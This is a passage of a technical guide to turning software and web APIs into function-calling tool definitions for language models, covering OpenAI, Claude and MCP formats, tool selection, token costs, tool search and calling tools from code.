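# Turning software tools into function-calling schemas for language models

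## How a function call works

Function calling, also known as tool calling, lets a language model use other software. A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot fetch a web page, query a database or check today's temperature, and it has no information beyond its training data. To make these things possible, a developer writes a program, called the application, that connects the model to outside software. The application offers the model a set of tools. A tool, which many developers call a function, is a piece of software functionality that can be run at the model's request, such as a weather lookup or a refund. The only information the model receives about a tool is its tool definition: a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts.

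When outside data or an outside action would help, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. Then it stops, and the application handles the call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". It never receives the code behind a tool, only the definition and whatever the application sends back. For example, the `get_horoscope` function in an OpenAI teaching example returns the same prediction for every star sign, that the person will befriend a baby otter next Tuesday, but the model can't discover this from a single exchange. Similarly, excellent code doesn't make a vague definition any clearer to the model.

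### One call from start to finish

In its guide to function calling, OpenAI divides the process into five steps and uses a question about the weather in Paris. The example below does the same, in the format of OpenAI's Responses API, the interface that GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calls. (An API is the set of requests that a program can send to a service. JSON is a text notation for data, in which braces enclose named fields and square brackets enclose lists.)

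In the first step the application sends the user's question together with the definitions of its tools, here only one:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "input": "What is the weather in Paris?",
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "function",
      "name": "get_weather",
      "description": "Reports the current temperature and sky conditions in one city.",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
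        "properties": {
          "city": {
            "type": "string",
            "description": "City and country, such as Lima, Peru"
          },
          "units": {
            "type": "string",
            "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]
          }
        },
        "required": ["city", "units"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      },
      "strict": true
    }
  ]
}
```

In the second step the model replies with a tool call in place of an answer:

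```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Paris, France\", \"units\": \"celsius\"}"
}
```

The user didn't mention a temperature scale, but the definition lists `units` as required, so the model had to supply a value. Celsius is a sensible guess for a French city. Other guesses are worse, as in an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* where a user asks about the weather without naming a place. Claude Opus is much more likely than Claude Sonnet to ask for the location, and Sonnet may fill in New York instead.

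The third step belongs to the application alone. Its code decodes the arguments, finds the function that goes with the name `get_weather` and runs it. Nothing obliges the application to do so: it can check the arguments first, ask the user for permission, or refuse. Suppose that it goes ahead and the weather service returns this:

```json
{"temperature": 25, "conditions": "clear"}
```

In the fourth step the application makes a second request to the model, which now includes the tool result. The result repeats the `call_id`, so that the model can match it to the call:

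```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "{\"temperature\": 25, \"conditions\": \"clear\"}"
}
```

The model retains nothing between requests, so along with this item it needs the tool definitions, the original question and its own earlier call. The application can resend the whole history or, in the Responses API, give the ID of the previous response. If the application resends the history to a reasoning model, which produces intermediate working before it answers, the history must include that working.

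The fifth step is the answer that the user sees:

```json
{
  "type": "message",
  "content": [
    {"type": "output_text", "text": "It is 25°C and clear in Paris."}
  ]
}
```

The model could also have responded with another tool call, and the application would then have gone back to the third step. In Claude's API, each response has a field called `stop_reason`, and Anthropic advises developers to keep running tools and returning results while its value is `tool_use`. Any other value ends the loop, though the model may have refused or hit its length limit instead of finishing its answer. An agent is a model that runs in this loop, reading each result and deciding what to do next.

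Providers also run some tools on their own servers. Anthropic does this for tools such as web search and code execution, where the developer usually only enables the tool and reads the result. The model still writes a request, and other software carries it out.

### The parts of a tool definition

The definition in the first request has five fields. The `type` field is `function` for any tool whose arguments follow a schema. OpenAI also accepts the type `custom`, for tools that take free text, such as a block of Python code to execute.

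The application's code uses the `name` to find the right function, and the model uses it as a clue to what the tool does. The developer uses the `description` to explain what the tool does and when to use it, and how well it is worded matters a good deal.

The `parameters` field contains a schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating what a piece of JSON data may contain. The weather tool needs only a handful of its keywords:

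- `"type": "object"` means that the arguments come as a set of named fields.
- `properties` lists those fields and gives each a type, here `string` for both, and optionally a description, which the model also reads.
- `enum` limits a field to a fixed list of values. `"celsius"` passes and `"C"` fails.
- `required` lists the fields that every call must include.
- `"additionalProperties": false` rules out any field that the schema does not mention.

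OpenAI's libraries can generate a schema from types declared with Pydantic in Python or Zod in TypeScript, so developers do not have to write it all by hand.

The last field, `strict`, turns on strict mode, in which the provider forces the arguments to match the schema. Without strict mode, the model's arguments usually match the schema, but this isn't guaranteed.

OpenAI's list of fields doesn't include one for what the tool returns. If the description of `get_weather` doesn't cover the output, a model using the tool for the first time can get that information only from the result itself. OpenAI therefore recommends that the description cover the output as well as the inputs.

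### The same tool in three formats

Claude's format differs from OpenAI's mainly in its labels. Anthropic's *Define tools* asks for a `name`, a `description` and an `input_schema`, and the schema itself can stay as it was:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Reports the current temperature and sky conditions in one city.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
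      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "City and country, such as Lima, Peru"},
      "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["city", "units"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The third format does a different job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which one program, an MCP server, offers its tools to any compatible application. A weather company could publish one MCP server, and applications that use Claude, GPT or some other model could all connect to it. The specification page Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two main messages. With `tools/list` an application asks a server for its definitions, and with `tools/call` it asks the server to run a tool. The server would describe the weather tool like this:

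```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "title": "Current weather",
  "description": "Reports the current temperature and sky conditions in one city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "City and country, such as Lima, Peru"},
      "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["city", "units"],
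    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "temperature": {"type": "number"},
      "conditions": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["temperature", "conditions"]
  }
}
```

MCP messages pass between the application and the server. The application still has to give the model the tool definition in the provider's format, receive the model's call, forward it to the server as `tools/call`, and return the result to the model.

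| | OpenAI (Responses API) | Claude | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema for the arguments | `parameters` | `input_schema` | `inputSchema` |
| Schema for the result | none | none | `outputSchema` (optional) |
| Tool call | `function_call` item | `tool_use` block | `tools/call` message |
| Arguments | JSON text inside a string | JSON object in `input` | JSON object in `arguments` |
| Tool result | `function_call_output` item | `tool_result` block | `result` of the message |
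| Link from result to call | `call_id` | `tool_use_id` | `id` of the message |

Most of these differences are only in naming, but a few can break a program. OpenAI's arguments arrive as a string that the application must decode, whereas Claude's arrive ready to use. However, OpenAI's documentation for its Agents API shows the arguments as a plain object. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface also nests the name, description and schema inside a field called `function`.

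Naming rules can also differ. MCP permits dots, and its specification gives `admin.tools.list` as a valid example, but Claude's API accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so an application that passes that name along unchanged will get an error. Schema rules also differ. The July 2026 revision of MCP extended `inputSchema` to allow every keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema (Model Context Protocol, 2026), while OpenAI's strict mode supports only a subset. MCP's current draft makes the description optional, so the model may receive only a tool's name and schema.

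### Where the formats came from

Researchers had models calling tools before any provider sold the feature. In ReAct, a method from 2022, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a search, and a program extracts the actions from the text and adds their results to it. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI built function calling into its API. Developers could send GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a JSON schema for each function and get back JSON that named the function to run. In *OpenAI*, a blog post from the same day, the programmer Simon Willison described this as effectively an implementation of ReAct. The arguments could still deviate from the schema, and OpenAI says that in 2024 it launched Structured Outputs, the feature behind its strict mode. Anthropic introduced MCP that same year to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.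 The launch was in November, since the Model Context Protocol blog marked the project's first anniversary in November 2025. The revision of 28 July 2026 was the fifth release of the specification, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its main change, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), was to abolish sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to answer it. This affects how developers design tools, because a server that has to keep track of a shopping basket between calls now returns an identifier for it, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

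### Controlling whether and how often the model calls

By default, the model determines whether to call a tool. Developers can override this with the `tool_choice` setting, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer with slightly different accepted values.

| Effect | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The model may call tools or answer directly (default) | `auto` | `auto` |
| The model must call at least one tool | `required` | `any` |
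| The model must call one particular tool | the function's name | `tool` plus the name |
| The model may not call any tool | `none` | `none` |
| The model may call only some of the listed tools | `allowed_tools` | no equivalent value |

The two settings that force a call no longer work on Anthropic's newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 all reject them with an error. They do so because the API forces a call by writing the opening of the model's reply itself, which starts the reply inside a tool call and leaves the model no chance to reason first. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model would then reason inside the arguments, which would lower their quality. For models that still accept forced calls, Anthropic says in *Define tools* that its tests suggest writing the opening this way should not reduce performance.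 It publishes no figures for either statement. The two are compatible if the harm falls mainly on models that depend on reasoning before they act, as Anthropic says Fable 5.1 does.

On the newer models, a developer leaves `tool_choice` at `auto`, names the tool in the prompt ("Use the `get_weather` tool to answer"), and relies on strict mode to make the arguments match the schema. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 follows such instructions reliably, but they don't guarantee a tool call, so code that used to count on one now has to handle plain-text replies.

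A single response can also contain several calls. A user who asks about the weather in Paris and in Lima may trigger two calls to `get_weather`, each with its own ID. OpenAI advises developers to write their code as though there will always be more than one call. The application chooses the order in which the calls run. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* suggests running lookups at the same time to save time, and running tools one after another when they change something or depend on each other's effects. The application must return a result for every call, including any it skips.

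With Claude, the application must return all of these results in one message. If it returns them separately, Claude becomes less likely to make parallel calls later in the conversation, because the history serves as an example of calls made one at a time. Developers who want only one call at a time can set `parallel_tool_calls` to false in OpenAI's API, or `disable_parallel_tool_use` to true in Claude's `tool_choice`.

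### How a definition reaches the model

The provider converts the function definition to text and puts it in the prompt. OpenAI inserts definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on.

Anthropic publishes the template it uses, which begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools" and continues with formatting instructions for the calls. The tool definitions follow in JSON Schema form, and the developer's system prompt comes after them. The template also states that the model's output need not be valid XML, because regular expressions (search patterns for text) will parse it. The application therefore receives a `tool_use` block that Anthropic has reconstructed from the model's text.

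OpenAI does not publish the equivalent text for its main commercial models, but it does for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their prompt format is called Harmony. On its page for the software that produces the format, OpenAI shows definitions that have turned from JSON into something like TypeScript, a programming language with declared types. In that style the weather tool would read roughly as follows:

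```typescript
namespace functions {

// Reports the current temperature and sky conditions in one city.
type get_weather = (_: {
  // City and country, such as Lima, Peru
  city: string,
  units: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;

}
```

The descriptions have become comments, and the `enum` has become a choice between two strings. An optional field would carry a question mark after its name. The return type is `any`, which again gives the model no information about the result. TypeScript has no notation for some limits that JSON Schema can express, such as a maximum string length, so they have no obvious place in the text the model reads. A developer who runs gpt-oss without a ready-made serving program has to reproduce the format exactly, because the models do not work correctly without it.

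A tool definition therefore works as an instruction. The words "current temperature" in a description affect the model's output much as a sentence in the system prompt does, and the model can misinterpret either one. Training a model on a particular tool also helps it call that tool reliably. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, including one that runs shell commands and one that edits files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents, though it gives no measurements.

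The second consequence is cost. Models read text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill for each one. Tool definitions count as input tokens and take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 adds 286 tokens of its own instructions whenever a request includes a tool, in addition to the definitions. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which still accepts forced calls, forcing one raises that overhead from 286 tokens to 406.

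An agent incurs these costs again on every pass through the loop. Providers reduce them with prompt caching, which discounts the start of a prompt when it exactly matches the start of a recent one. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should therefore list their tools in the same order every time. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting also preserves the discount, because it lets an application limit which tools the model can choose for one request without changing the list of definitions.

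## Choosing which tools the model sees

Most companies that want a language model to use their software already have a web API. A converter can turn the API into tools automatically, one per operation, but the resulting list is often far too long. GitHub's API has 1,114 operations, by the count in *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025), while GitHub's own MCP server offered 51 tools.

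### Converting an existing API

OpenAPI is a standard format for describing a web API. An OpenAPI description lists the API's operations, each of which combines an HTTP method (GET to read, POST to create, DELETE to remove and so on) with a path. A made-up shop might describe one operation like this:

```yaml
/customers/{customer_id}/orders:
  post:
    operationId: createOrder
    summary: Creates an order for one customer.
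    parameters:
      - name: customer_id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: {type: string}
      - name: notify
        in: query
        schema: {type: boolean}
    requestBody:
      required: true
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            properties:
              product_code: {type: string}
              quantity: {type: integer}
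            required: [product_code, quantity]
    security:
      - apiKey: []
```

A converter produces this MCP tool from it:

```json
{
  "name": "createOrder",
  "description": "Creates an order for one customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {"type": "string"},
      "notify": {"type": "boolean"},
      "product_code": {"type": "string"},
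      "quantity": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "product_code", "quantity"]
  }
}
```

The `operationId` becomes the tool's name and the summary becomes its description. The converter gathers the fields from the path, the query string and the body into one object, and keeps their types. The `security` entry has no counterpart in the tool. The API key stays in the server's settings and the generated code adds it to every request, so the model never handles it. The same code puts each argument back where the API expects it:

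```
POST /customers/C-204/orders?notify=true
{"product_code": "LAMP-3", "quantity": 2}
```

*Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (Agarwal, Gupta et al., 2025) describes nearly the same steps for generating Python functions at IBM. When an operation has no `operationId`, FastMCP, a popular open-source library for building MCP servers, names the tool after the operation's summary, or after its method and path if there is no summary either. It cuts names to 56 characters and appends a number to duplicates. The number lets the software tell the tools apart, but it gives the model no information about how they differ.

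Mastouri and colleagues built a converter called AutoMCP and ran it on the OpenAPI descriptions of 77 real services. They tested 2,190 of the resulting tools, and 1,666 (76%) worked. Every tested tool worked in 59 of the services, while all or most failed in 15 of the other 18. Two services, Stripe and GitHub, account for 232 of the 524 failures, so a different sample of services could have given a quite different percentage.

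The causes lay in the OpenAPI descriptions, which often didn't match how the service behaved. Some services had more than one defect:

| Defect in the OpenAPI description | Services | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication method missing or wrong | 8 | 416 |
| Base address missing, relative or left as a placeholder | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix mentioned only in the documentation | 5 | 121 |
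| Operation marked as public although it needs credentials | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 4 |

A single correction can make a whole service usable. The researchers wrote a second program that compares each OpenAPI description with the vendor's documentation and has GPT-4.1 draft corrections. These raised the share of working tools to 94.2%. Three of the 19 corrections were wrong, including two that used the dummy address `https://api.example.com`. The corrections also broke ten tools that had worked.

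These percentages measure whether the calls worked. In every trial the researchers told the model which tool to call and supplied valid values, so the trials don't show whether a model would have found the right tool by itself. OpenAPI gives a model little help with choosing a tool because, as Dunkel (2026) points out in *DADL*, the format has no place for advice such as which operation to call first.

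A converted server also goes out of date when the API changes. *DeltaMCP* (2026) presents a program that compares the old and new OpenAPI descriptions and uses a fine-tuned model to rewrite only the affected tools, so the developer doesn't have to regenerate the server and lose any changes made by hand.

### The case against one tool per operation

FastMCP's documentation recommends conversion for prototypes and warns that models do significantly better with servers that a developer has designed for them, though it gives no figures. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* explains the difference with the example of an address book. An ordinary program can go through a thousand contacts with very little computation. A model that calls `list_contacts` has to read all thousand, token by token, and they stay in its context window. A `search_contacts` tool searches the contacts in code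 and returns one entry.

The same reasoning applies to tasks with several steps. Suppose a user wants to meet a colleague next week. The model must find the colleague with `list_users`, read both calendars with `list_events`, work out a free hour and book it with `create_event`. Each step requires another pass through the model and could go wrong. Anthropic suggests a single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and makes the booking. Similarly, `get_customer_context` can replace three tools that fetch a customer's record, transactions and notes.

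These combined tools have a drawback that Anthropic doesn't discuss. A model with only `schedule_event` can't tell the user what is on Thursday's calendar. Anthropic advises starting with a few tools for the most valuable tasks and then adding more, which works if the developer knows what those tasks are. A general assistant, whose users may ask for anything, also needs some of the smaller tools.

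OpenAI gives narrower advice that carries less risk. If the application always calls `mark_location` after `query_location`, the developer should put the marking inside the query function. And the model shouldn't have to fill in an argument that the application already knows. In OpenAI's example the user has already picked an order from a menu, so `submit_refund` takes no arguments and the application's code supplies the order:

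```python
def submit_refund():
    return payments.refund(order_id=session.selected_order)
```

Removing the order number argument prevents the model from mistyping the number or taking one from the wrong message. However, the function then works only when exactly one order is selected. If a customer asks for refunds on two orders in one message, the model can't specify which order to refund, so the argument has to be restored.

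Vendors shorten their tool lists mainly by leaving operations out. Mastouri and colleagues matched 42 official MCP servers with the OpenAPI descriptions of the same services and found that the median server covers 19% of the operations. The median falls from 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations to 6% for those with more than 300. Developers favoured operations that read or list data and mostly dropped those that delete data or manage passwords, permissions and settings. About 90% of the tools correspond to a single operation, so the combined tools that Anthropic recommends are the exception. The study didn't compare these servers with fuller or more consolidated ones, so it doesn't show whether the developers chose well.

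### Merging operations under one tool

Anthropic also recommends merging related operations in a more mechanical way. Its example is a set of tools for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Instead of `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, Anthropic would have one tool with an `action` parameter. Its schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
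    "action": {"type": "string", "enum": ["create", "review", "merge"]},
    "title": {"type": "string"},
    "branch": {"type": "string"},
    "number": {"type": "integer"},
    "verdict": {"type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "reject"]}
  },
  "required": ["action"]
}
```

The list of tools is now shorter, but the schema is weaker. A separate `merge_pr` tool could require `number`, but the combined tool can require only `action`, because every other field is irrelevant to at least one action. The call `{"action": "merge", "title": "Fix typo"}` passes the schema even though it doesn't identify a pull request. This goes against OpenAI's advice to write schemas that can't express an invalid call.

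FastMCP makes the same tradeoff when an API accepts several variants of one object. In its example, a pet can be a cat or a dog, each with its own fields. FastMCP puts all the fields in one flat list and marks those that belong to only one variant as optional. A call that gives a cat the dog field `packSize` therefore passes FastMCP's check, but the API rejects it. The reason given in FastMCP's documentation is that models fill in flat schemas more reliably. That may well be true, but neither FastMCP nor Anthropic publishes a test comparing merged tools with separate ones.

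Some evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, counts against merging tools. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the developers wanted Claude to ask the user questions, and first added a list of questions to the existing tool for presenting a plan. This confused the model, which had to present a plan and ask about it in the same call. A separate tool for questions worked well. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that merging helps only when the operations serve the same purpose.

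The merged tools that Mastouri and colleagues found on official servers mostly fit that description. The most common kind combines listing all items with fetching a single one. It takes an optional identifier and returns the whole list if the model leaves it out, so the merged schema is almost as strict as the originals. Another kind combines several changes of state. For example, GitGuardian, a security company, has one tool to assign, resolve, ignore or reopen an incident, and all of these actions apply to an existing incident. Anthropic's own example, which merges the tools for creating, reviewing and merging a pull request, is one of the harder cases for its advice because those actions have much less in common. If a merged tool both reads and writes, the application also can't permit one without the other by tool name alone.

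Mastouri and colleagues automatically removed the types of operation that vendors usually omit and merged pairs of list and fetch operations, which cut the median number of tools per service from 73 to 49. They tested 232 of the merged operations, and all still worked. But 49 tools is a long list for one service, and many agents connect to several.

### What a large tool set costs

The most visible drawback is the number of tokens the definitions use. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, gives approximate figures for an agent connected to five MCP servers. Sentry, Grafana and Splunk are software monitoring services. The last column shows the average number of tokens per tool.

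| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

The number of tools doesn't reliably predict how many tokens their definitions use. Slack's 11 tools use almost as many tokens as GitHub's 35. Atlassian's *MCP Compression* reports 94 tools on GitHub's server but only 17,600 tokens, or about 190 per tool, a quarter of Anthropic's per-tool figure. The two companies probably measured different versions of the server and may have counted tokens differently. Developers should therefore measure the definitions they use.

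The model also picks the wrong tool more often when it has more to choose from. Mastouri and colleagues cite *LongFuncEval*, in which Kate and colleagues (2025) measured drops in performance of between 7% and 85%, depending on the model, as the number of tools grew. Agarwal and colleagues tested three open models on two APIs, with 42 tools for the sales program Salesloft and 86 for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The models chose the right tool about 10% less often with Kubernetes. The researchers attribute this mainly to the number of tools, but many of the Kubernetes tools also have similar names and related functions, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

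OpenAI suggests that developers offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but calls this "just a soft suggestion" and tells them to test different numbers. Claude Code has about 20 tools, and its developers often review whether it needs them all. A single official server can nearly reach OpenAI's suggested limit, since the median server in the collection studied by Mastouri and colleagues offers 18 tools.

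Tools that are reasonable by themselves can also make an agent less effective when it has them together. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* calls this tool-space interference. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail. Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that can already browse the web and run commands. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, the agents can use GitHub through the website, the `git` command or an MCP tool. These don't share state, so switching branches in the browser leaves the command line on the old branch, and permission to use the MCP tool doesn't log the browser in. An agent that changes from one to another halfway through a task can end up working on the wrong branch.

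Microsoft's researchers started 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries and inspected their tools to see how common such problems might be. Most servers had four tools or fewer. The largest had 256, and the next ten had more than 100 each. The researchers found 775 tools whose names clashed with a tool on another server. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` appeared on 11 each. When two connected servers use the same name, OpenAI's Agents SDK stops with an error. Claude Code avoids the clash by adding a prefix to each name.

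A prefix determines which tool the software runs, but the model may still have trouble choosing. Microsoft's list of search tools includes `web_search`, `search_web`, `websearch`, `google_search` and `ai_web_search`. These names are unique, but none gives a reason to prefer one tool over another. The simplest remedy is to connect only one. An MCP server presents the same tools to every application. Mastouri and colleagues checked whether 87 servers let users switch some tools off, and only 23 did. The application can still drop unwanted definitions before it passes the list to the model.

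### Loading definitions on demand

Sometimes an agent does need hundreds of tools, though rarely more than a few for any one task. Tool search keeps most definitions out of the prompt until the model looks for them. In Claude's API it works as follows:

1. The application sends all its definitions as usual, along with a search tool, and adds `"defer_loading": true` to every definition that can wait. The API leaves these out of the prompt.
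2. When the model needs something it doesn't have, it calls the search tool with a query such as "github".
3. The search tool compares the query with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and returns references to the best matches, usually three to five.
4. The API replaces the references with full definitions, and the model can then call those tools in the ordinary way.

Anthropic provides two search methods. One matches character patterns, and the other uses BM25, a standard formula, to rank texts by the words they share with the query. Developers can also supply their own search method. The deferred definitions are not in the initial prompt, so loading them later doesn't change the start of the prompt, and the prompt caching discount still applies.

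In Anthropic's example, tool search reduced the tokens in use before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. (Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but its own numbers give 89%.) In internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained much less because it already coped better with the full list. Both models are now old, and current ones may gain even less accuracy, but the token saving doesn't depend on the model in this way.

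OpenAI offers tool search for GPT-5.4 and later models. Developers can group tools into namespaces such as `billing` or `shipping`, each with a short description that helps the model decide what to load.

An application can get the same effect without any support from the provider. Atlassian's `mcp-compressor` sits between the application and an MCP server and replaces all the server's tools with two. The model calls `get_tool_schema` to read one tool's definition and `invoke_tool` to run it. The developer chooses how much the model sees at the start. The definitions of GitHub's 94 tools normally take up 17,600 tokens. This falls to 3,900 if the model still gets names, arguments and fairly full descriptions, and to 500 if it gets no list and must ask for one. Atlassian says this had almost no effect on quality in its tests, but it doesn't publish the results. Dunkel's system also has two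 tools, `search` and `execute`, and shrinks the listing of 1,833 tools from about 142,000 tokens to about 1,000, not counting the definitions the model then looks up.

Agarwal and colleagues have the application do the search instead. Their program compares the user's question with all the tool descriptions and passes only the closest matches to the model. This saves the model a step, but the program has to predict from the opening question which tools the whole task will need, while a model that does its own searching can search again partway through.

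All of these methods depend on the search finding the right tool. Anthropic contrasts `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description mentions dates, status, shipping and payment. A model looking for a customer's shipping details could easily miss the first. A model also can't search for a tool it has no reason to expect, so Anthropic suggests naming the available services in the system prompt and always keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. Searching also takes time. Anthropic recommends it when there are at least about ten tools or 10,000 tokens of definitions, and sees less benefit when the agent uses all its tools in every session.

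### Calling tools from code

Tool search doesn't reduce the results that tools return, which also accumulate in the context window. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which team members went over their travel budget. The agent has one tool that lists the team, one that returns a person's expenses and one that returns the budget for each grade. With 20 people and 50 to 100 expense items each, the model has to make more than 20 calls, read 1,000 to 2,000 items and add them up itself.

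With what Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that does this work:

```python
import json

team = await get_team_members("engineering")
over_budget = []
for person in team:
    items = await get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    budget = await get_budget_by_level(person["level"])
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > budget["travel_limit"]:
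        over_budget.append({"name": person["name"], "spent": spent})
print(json.dumps(over_budget))
```

To allow this, the developer adds the code execution tool and lists it in the `allowed_callers` field of each tool that programs may use. The API turns those tools' definitions into Python functions. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. When it calls `get_expenses`, it pauses and the application receives an ordinary tool call, marked as coming from code. The application returns the result to the program, not to the model. Only the text that the program prints at the end, here a few names and amounts, enters the context window. Because the program picks fields out of the results, the developer must describe the format of each result precisely.

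Anthropic found that this lowered average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. Anthropic later applied the same idea to web search, letting the model filter search results in code before reading them. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did 11% better on average across two benchmarks with this filtering and used 24% fewer input tokens.

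Anthropic sells the feature, so tests by others carry more weight. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports results for 14 models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used set of tests that compares a model's tool calls with the expected ones. For 11 of the models, calls from code were at least as accurate as calls in JSON. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes a fair way to compare the two formats. Each model receives the same functions either as JSON definitions or as a Python module, and the Python functions only record their arguments. To find the circumference of one shape and the area of another, a model writes two JSON calls or one script with two lines. Because no real results come back, such a test measures whether the model can express the right calls, but it leaves out the main advantage of code, which is keeping long results out of the context window.

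Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTool*, tested that advantage on tasks with real MCP servers. HyperTool is a single tool whose argument is a block of code, and the code can call all the other tools. The researchers trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 to use it, and trained a second copy of each on the same tasks to make ordinary calls one at a time. The smaller model solved 33.3% of the tasks with code and 20.9% without, and the larger one 35.3% and 24.2%. (The paper's abstract gives larger gains, but those are over models that had no such training.)

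The saving varied widely by type of task. Overall, the smaller model used 15% fewer tokens per task with code than without it (816,000 versus 955,000). In financial analysis, which mostly involves fetching numbers and calculating with them, its token use fell from 916,000 to 199,000 and its accuracy almost doubled. In web search, its token use rose from 861,000 to 1,379,000, while accuracy improved by only two percentage points. This fits how the method works, since a program can add up expenses without the model's help, but the model has to read a web page before deciding where to look next. Du and colleagues therefore advise returning a result to the model whenever it might change the plan.

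In the same paper, the smaller model did worse when it could choose between code and ordinary calls (26.9%) than when it had only code (33.3%). Claude's API allows both side by side. A larger model may have no trouble choosing, but the finding is a reason to test the combination before relying on it.

Calling tools from code can fail in additional ways. Atlassian points out that it works only if the model writes a program that runs, and prefers ordinary calls for simple lookups. *Beyond Plain MCP* also cites a study in which calling MCP tools from code saved tokens and time but gave attackers more opportunities.

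### A token budget for six servers

A worked example shows the effect of both remedies. Suppose an agent is connected to the five servers in the table above and to Jira, a task-tracking program whose definitions add 17,000 tokens, for a total of 72,000. The agent makes ten calls, one after another, and each returns 2,000 tokens.

If the application loads every tool definition, it sends 11 requests, one for each call and one for the final answer. Every request includes all the definitions, for a total of 792,000 tokens. The model also reads the first result in each of the ten requests that follow it, the second in nine, and so on, which makes 55 readings of 2,000 tokens each, or 110,000 tokens.

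By Anthropic's figures, tool search uses about 500 tokens for the search tool and 3,000 for the definitions it finds. Counting one extra request for the search, definitions total 39,000 tokens over the whole task. The results still take up 110,000 tokens, which is now more than the definitions. If the model can also make all ten calls from one program that prints 500 tokens, the task needs only three requests: one to search, one to write the program and one to answer.

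| Tokens | Everything loaded | Tool search | Tool search and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, all requests | 792,000 | 39,000 | 7,500 |
| Results, all requests | 110,000 | 110,000 | 500 |
| Total | 902,000 | 149,000 | 8,000 |
| In the context window at the end | 92,000 | 23,500 | 4,000 |

The table leaves out the system prompt, the conversation and whatever the model writes, including the program. Prompt caching would narrow the gap in price but not in context window use. The last column is a best case because it assumes that the model can plan all ten calls before seeing any result. Real tasks probably seldom allow this from start to finish, since Anthropic measured savings of 37% and Du and colleagues measured 15%.

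## Writing tool names and descriptions

Because a model never sees a tool's code, it has to guess at anything the definition leaves out. OpenAI suggests an "intern test," in which the developer asks whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets, then adds the answers to any questions the intern would ask. Anthropic advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, spelling out what the team takes for granted, such as special query formats, niche terms and how records relate to each other.

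### What a description should cover

The `createOrder` tool generated from the shop's API had a one-sentence description, "Creates an order for one customer." An intern would soon ask where to find the customer's number and whether the call charges anyone. A fuller definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "shop_create_order",
  "description": "Places an order for one existing customer and charges the card on file. Use it only after the customer has confirmed the product and quantity. To change an order that already exists, use shop_update_order instead. Each call orders one product, so two products need two calls. Returns the order number and delivery date, but not the price.",
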